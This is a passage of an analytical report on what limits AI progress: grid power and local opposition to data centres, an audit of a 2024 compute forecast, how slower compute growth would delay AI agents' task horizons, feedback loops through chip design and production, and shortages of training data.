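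Local opposition is growing too. Fortune (2026) reports that cancellations of American data centre projects rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which also counts delays, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in that quarter, worth about $130 billion. Data Center Watch counted at least 48 in all of 2025, worth $156 billion.

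The projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts, which is small compared with the 106 gigawatts that analysts at BloombergNEF expect American data centres to need by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Local opposition also does not always stop a project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

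Companies can also avoid the queue by generating power on site, or *behind the meter*. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that follows the chip and data centre industries, reports that Microsoft has signed contracts for over 5 gigawatts of such power this year, more than all the projects cancelled in 2025 would have used. Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines at one site and 900 megawatts of fuel cells at another. Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to serve more than half of new American data centres each year by 2028.

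Power from a developer's own gas plants costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that paying for its own gas plants and fuel would add about 20% to what a developer spends on chips. Epoch expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computing falls faster than the amount of electricity it needs. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, a 40% surcharge cancels about 15 months of hardware progress. A developer would rather pay that than wait four and a half years for a grid connection.

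This evidence suggests that electricity raises costs and delays particular projects more than it limits total AI capacity. The main doubt is whether this holds at larger scale, since signed contracts do not guarantee working power plants, and large gas plants need pipelines, which can face the same opposition as data centres. Epoch AI thought that building more than about 100 gigawatts for AI would take unprecedented effort. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that doubled every year, it would pass 100 gigawatts in the second half of 2027.

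### Checking a forecast from 2024

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Such a run would use about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just released. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on growth and chip manufacturing the second.

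| | Forecast in 2024 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4× growth a year | 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 3 times the forecast path |
| TSMC's packaging capacity | 30–100% growth a year | Almost 90% growth in 2025 |
| Sales of high-bandwidth memory | About 60% growth a year | From $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 |
| Largest single site | 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 | About 1.1 gigawatts by 2026 |
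| Power for AI data centres | About 30 gigawatts in the US by 2030 | About 30 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| First limit | Power, then chips | Packaging, then memory |

The supply forecasts were too cautious. The comparison for power overstates the error, because the study's forecast is for the United States and the 30 gigawatts is for the world. But even if only a third of the 30 gigawatts is American, US AI capacity more than tripled in two years from the study's starting figure of 3 gigawatts. The study had expected growth of about 47% a year.

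The study's ranking of the limits has been wrong so far. Chip production grew faster than expected, but demand grew faster still, so chips have been a tighter constraint than power. Power has also been less limiting because companies found ways around the grid that the study had mentioned but left out of its central estimate.

It is harder to say whether training runs are still on schedule, because developers no longer publish the figures needed to check. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, according to Epoch AI. For the largest run to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year from that level. The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than that, so the largest developers would have to keep increasing their share of it or use a larger share of their chips for each run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still concluded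 that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy, a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and the automation of research as the most credible reasons why they might not.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI agents. They started from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, more compute helps in two ways, by allowing larger training runs and by paying for experiments that improve the methods. This gives

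growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute, about 0.45, and λ/β is the returns to research. The 1 represents the larger training runs and λ/β the better methods. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

Suppose a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year and its models' time horizon has been doubling every seven months. If the developer becomes so large that its compute can grow only as fast as the world's new capacity, 2.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles every 10.6 months instead.

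For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. If the models have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

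The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better methods, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Their data on two families of models weakly suggested that extra compute yields smaller gains at larger scales. Including this effect mattered more, raising the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

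The opposite has happened since then, and METR's time horizons now double about every four months. In OpenAI's past data, compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate, so a four-month doubling would imply that compute is growing about eightfold a year. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing three- to fourfold a year, and cheaper chips raise compute growth to perhaps four- to fivefold. The extra speed must come from something outside the model, such as the spread of reinforcement learning or the work that AI agents do on research.

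This makes the 2033 date look late. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, and a month of work is about 170 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. Those doublings would take 15 months at the current pace and 27 months at the old one. Even if progress immediately slowed to half the old pace, models would reach month-long tasks in 2030. The proportional relationship may still hold for a slowdown, since a one-off gain from a new training method would not protect a developer from slowing down if it stopped receiving chips.

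Shortages of this kind slow the loop without stopping it. Memory makers, builders and power companies keep adding capacity, so developers can still train larger models each year, but later than planned. The loop would stop only if capacity stopped growing and research on the existing chips also stopped making progress. A war that closed TSMC's factories or a national ban on new data centres could stop capacity growth, but neither would matter much to a developer whose software loop was already strong enough to accelerate on fixed hardware. For a weaker loop, the growth of chip supply determines the long-run pace.

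### Loops through chip design and chip production

AI might also speed up the supply of chips. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the work AI takes over. In a *software* explosion, AI improves only the algorithms and other software. In an *AI-technology* explosion, it also designs better chips. In a *full-stack* explosion, it also helps produce more of them, which eventually means running and building factories.

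The loops differ mainly in how long an improvement takes to have an effect. Better software works on every chip a developer already owns, so engineers can use it within days, or within months if it needs a new training run.

A better chip design has to pass testing and then go through production at TSMC, which takes about four months even for a finished design. The new design also improves only the chips that manufacturers make afterwards. Suppose AI doubles the speed of every new chip from today. If the world's stock of chips would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of next year's stock is new, and total capacity ends up 1.6 times as large as it would have been. If the stock would have grown only 1.5-fold, capacity ends up 1.33 times as large. A shortage of memory or packaging also weakens the chip-design loop, because fewer chips carry the new design.

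This loop has already begun in a small way, since Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its own AI chips. But Nvidia releases a new generation of chips only every year or two, and each generation also depends on manufacturing advances that AI has not yet been shown to speed up.

Chip production takes even longer to expand. A new factory planned with AI's help today would make its first large batches of chips around 2031. By then, a developer could complete ten five-month rounds of software improvement. Expanding an existing factory takes about two years, or almost five such rounds. AI can shorten some of this work by planning projects better, and Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction, though it calls this very speculative. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for machines, permits and test results, where extra thinking helps less.

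The slow loops can still matter if the fast one fades, since Forethought considers chip production the most likely of the three to sustain acceleration. A software loop that stalled in 2028 could restart a few years later, when new factories supplied more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

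## Limits from data

Extra chips are useful for pre-training only if a developer also has enough text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer can use extra compute for a larger model, more text or both. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. One part of a model's loss shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the text grows, so enlarging only the model does not reduce the second part.

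Under this rule, compute rises with the square of the amount of text. A run with 100 times the compute needs 10 times as many tokens, and if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, text has to grow about 2.1-fold. Datasets for frontier language models have grown about 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, estimated in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the internet grows only about 7% a year.

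### How much text is left

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It estimated the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from web pages and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than hand-picked collections, and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) therefore raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

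The web pages in Google's index contain about 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10–40% of web text is good enough for training after duplicates are removed, and that training on the same text repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much. Training three times on a fifth of the indexed text would be equivalent to training once on about 300 trillion tokens.

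By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough text for a training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times Grok 4's. They expected a run that large in 2028. But many developers *overtrain*, which means they train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends so that it is cheaper to run. With fivefold overtraining, the text runs out in 2027, and with 100-fold overtraining it ran out in 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100-fold. If that is right, some developers have already run out of new public text, yet AI progress has not stopped.

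In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still put the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and wrote that datasets were approaching that limit. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on more than that, so it can't be a hard limit.

A developer that runs out of text can still enlarge its model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could eventually improve the model as much as using 100 times more compute would if text were unlimited, but each enlargement helps less than the last. Images and video might add the equivalent of 1,650 trillion tokens, if models can learn as much from them as from text.

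Reinforcement learning needs much less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of problems with checkable answers and produced trillions of tokens of its own attempts. The developer then needs compute more than text. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the shortage of good text held back progress in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

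### Whether better data explains the falling cost of training

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more compute and better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argued that much of the progress they credit to algorithms comes from better data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter those pages, have models write practice problems, and pay doctors, scientists and other experts for worked answers. For reinforcement learning, they also build *environments*, such as a copy of a shopping website where a model can practise completing orders.

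Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Millidge was fairly sure of the argument from experience but had no measurements, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

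For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that size, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching recipes was worth 3.7 times the compute. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Making both switches was worth only about 15 times the compute, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the two figures would give, so some of the gains overlapped.

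Most of these datasets were different selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment supports Millidge on filtering but didn't test synthetic data, expert answers or environments. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Patel and Han add that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which experiments on small models can't show.

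Anson Ho of Epoch AI agrees that data matters a great deal but is not convinced that data improvements are large enough to explain the estimated progress. Patel and Han found that better datasets gave a 12-fold gain over six years, a tiny part of the million-fold gain that Ho's best guess implies for the same length of time. Distillation and synthetic data could fill much of the gap, but some of the studies Ho reviewed tried to exclude models trained in those ways and still found very fast progress. In favor of the data explanation, Ho notes that models kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than methods whose benefits appear only in larger runs.

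The answer also depends on how researchers measure progress. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress from loss on Wikipedia and news text, and expert-written maths problems probably do little to help a model predict Wikipedia. In a forum comment, *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, one reader made a similar point about Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which also measured loss. Millidge's argument therefore explains the faster estimates, which use benchmarks, better than it explains those that use loss.

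### Methods that need less text

If progress comes mostly from better data, and good text is running out, progress should slow. Cunningham and colleagues mention the reply that most gains in algorithmic efficiency also reduce the amount of data a model needs, and they attribute it to Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. The formula in that paper has separate rates of improvement for parameters and tokens. Its central estimates imply that a token became worth about 2.5 times as much each year, and a parameter only about 1.06 times as much.

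At those rates, a developer whose compute grows 4.5-fold a year would need about 1.4 times as much text each year, instead of 2.1 times, to keep the two parts of the loss in balance. Starting from V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at the end of 2024, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would last until about 2034 instead of the end of 2028. With a fixed number of chips, as in the strict test for self-sustaining acceleration, the text needed would fall by about a third each year. This is a strong argument against the worry that developers will run out of text.

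The evidence for the split between the two rates is weak, however, because only the combined rate is statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also couldn't tell whether models had become better at using text or the text had improved. If Millidge is right, much of the gain came from picking the best parts of a limited stock of text, and developers can't keep doing that indefinitely.

### Data inside and outside the loop

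Some data is already part of the feedback loop, because AI models write training examples, filter web pages and grade other models' answers. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in datasets look like work automated researchers could do by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Wider use of AI also produces more data and more revenue to pay for it, so Cunningham and colleagues include data in their economic loops. Customers can limit the supply of this data, though, and Forethought observes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

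Other data still depends on people. Programs can test whether code runs but can't reliably judge whether a research plan was wise or a negotiation went well. For those judgments, a developer can use a model, with less certainty, or pay experts. Surge AI, which sells expert-made data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and Millidge put the revenue of its rival Scale AI at about the same. In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including environments. There are few other public figures.

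In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that top AI companies spent far more on compute than on data. They expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Anthropic's compute bill has grown so much since then that the reversal has probably not happened.

The data may be hard to get even if developers spend little on it. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Developers have plenty of code but few records of researchers deciding which experiment to run. They may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job.

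Data may become harder to improve once AI surpasses the best human experts. Until then, developers can collect examples of skills that people already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. After that, AI has to create examples better than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one. When AI invents a new training method, the next model will also have no textbooks or years of forum posts to learn it from.

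Forethought expects these problems to slow a software explosion without stopping it, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the penalty grows, so that the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each lasts 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought argues that the penalty stays about constant because every new method starts without a body of human writing about it. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet observed AI research in this position. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

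### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI might also get much better at research on algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into efficiency. A timer can measure a training program's speed thousands of times a day, so a model can practise making the program faster for as long as the developer has compute. There is no automatic score for managing a hospital ward, and each training example takes an expert's time.

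The table shows a hypothetical developer whose algorithmic efficiency doubles three times, each time faster than the last. The two cases differ in how many points each doubling adds to a score for broad ability.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 12 months | 9 months | 6.75 months |
| Broad gain with plenty of data | 10 points | 9 points | 8.1 points |
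| Gain per month | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Broad gain with scarce data | 10 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| Gain per month | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Training efficiency accelerates whether data is plentiful or scarce, with each doubling taking 25% less time than the last. Broad ability therefore accelerates only if the gain in ability per doubling shrinks by less than 25% each time. When data is scarce, the gain shrinks by more than that, so broad ability improves more slowly even as training efficiency improves faster.

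Even a narrow acceleration could be worth a lot of money. Cunningham and colleagues note that easily checked tasks include much of mathematics and programming, and coding agents already bring in a large part of AI companies' revenue. Skills learned on these tasks may also carry over to other work. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence on the benefits of reasoning methods came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether those benefits would extend to other fields.

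Forethought expects the gap to close quickly after a software explosion. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm trained networks that mastered each game. AI researchers could likewise use tasks whose results can be checked to develop an algorithm that learns other jobs from few examples. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Some companies would refuse to share such recordings, but Forethought expects competition to overcome most of that resistance.

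Millidge draws nearly the opposite lesson from the spending on expert data, arguing that if developers have to pay people to cover each skill by hand, today's models lack the learning ability that general AI would need. Covering every skill this way would also be slow and very expensive. The two sides disagree about how quickly AI can get better at learning from few examples, and Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much language models have improved at this so far.
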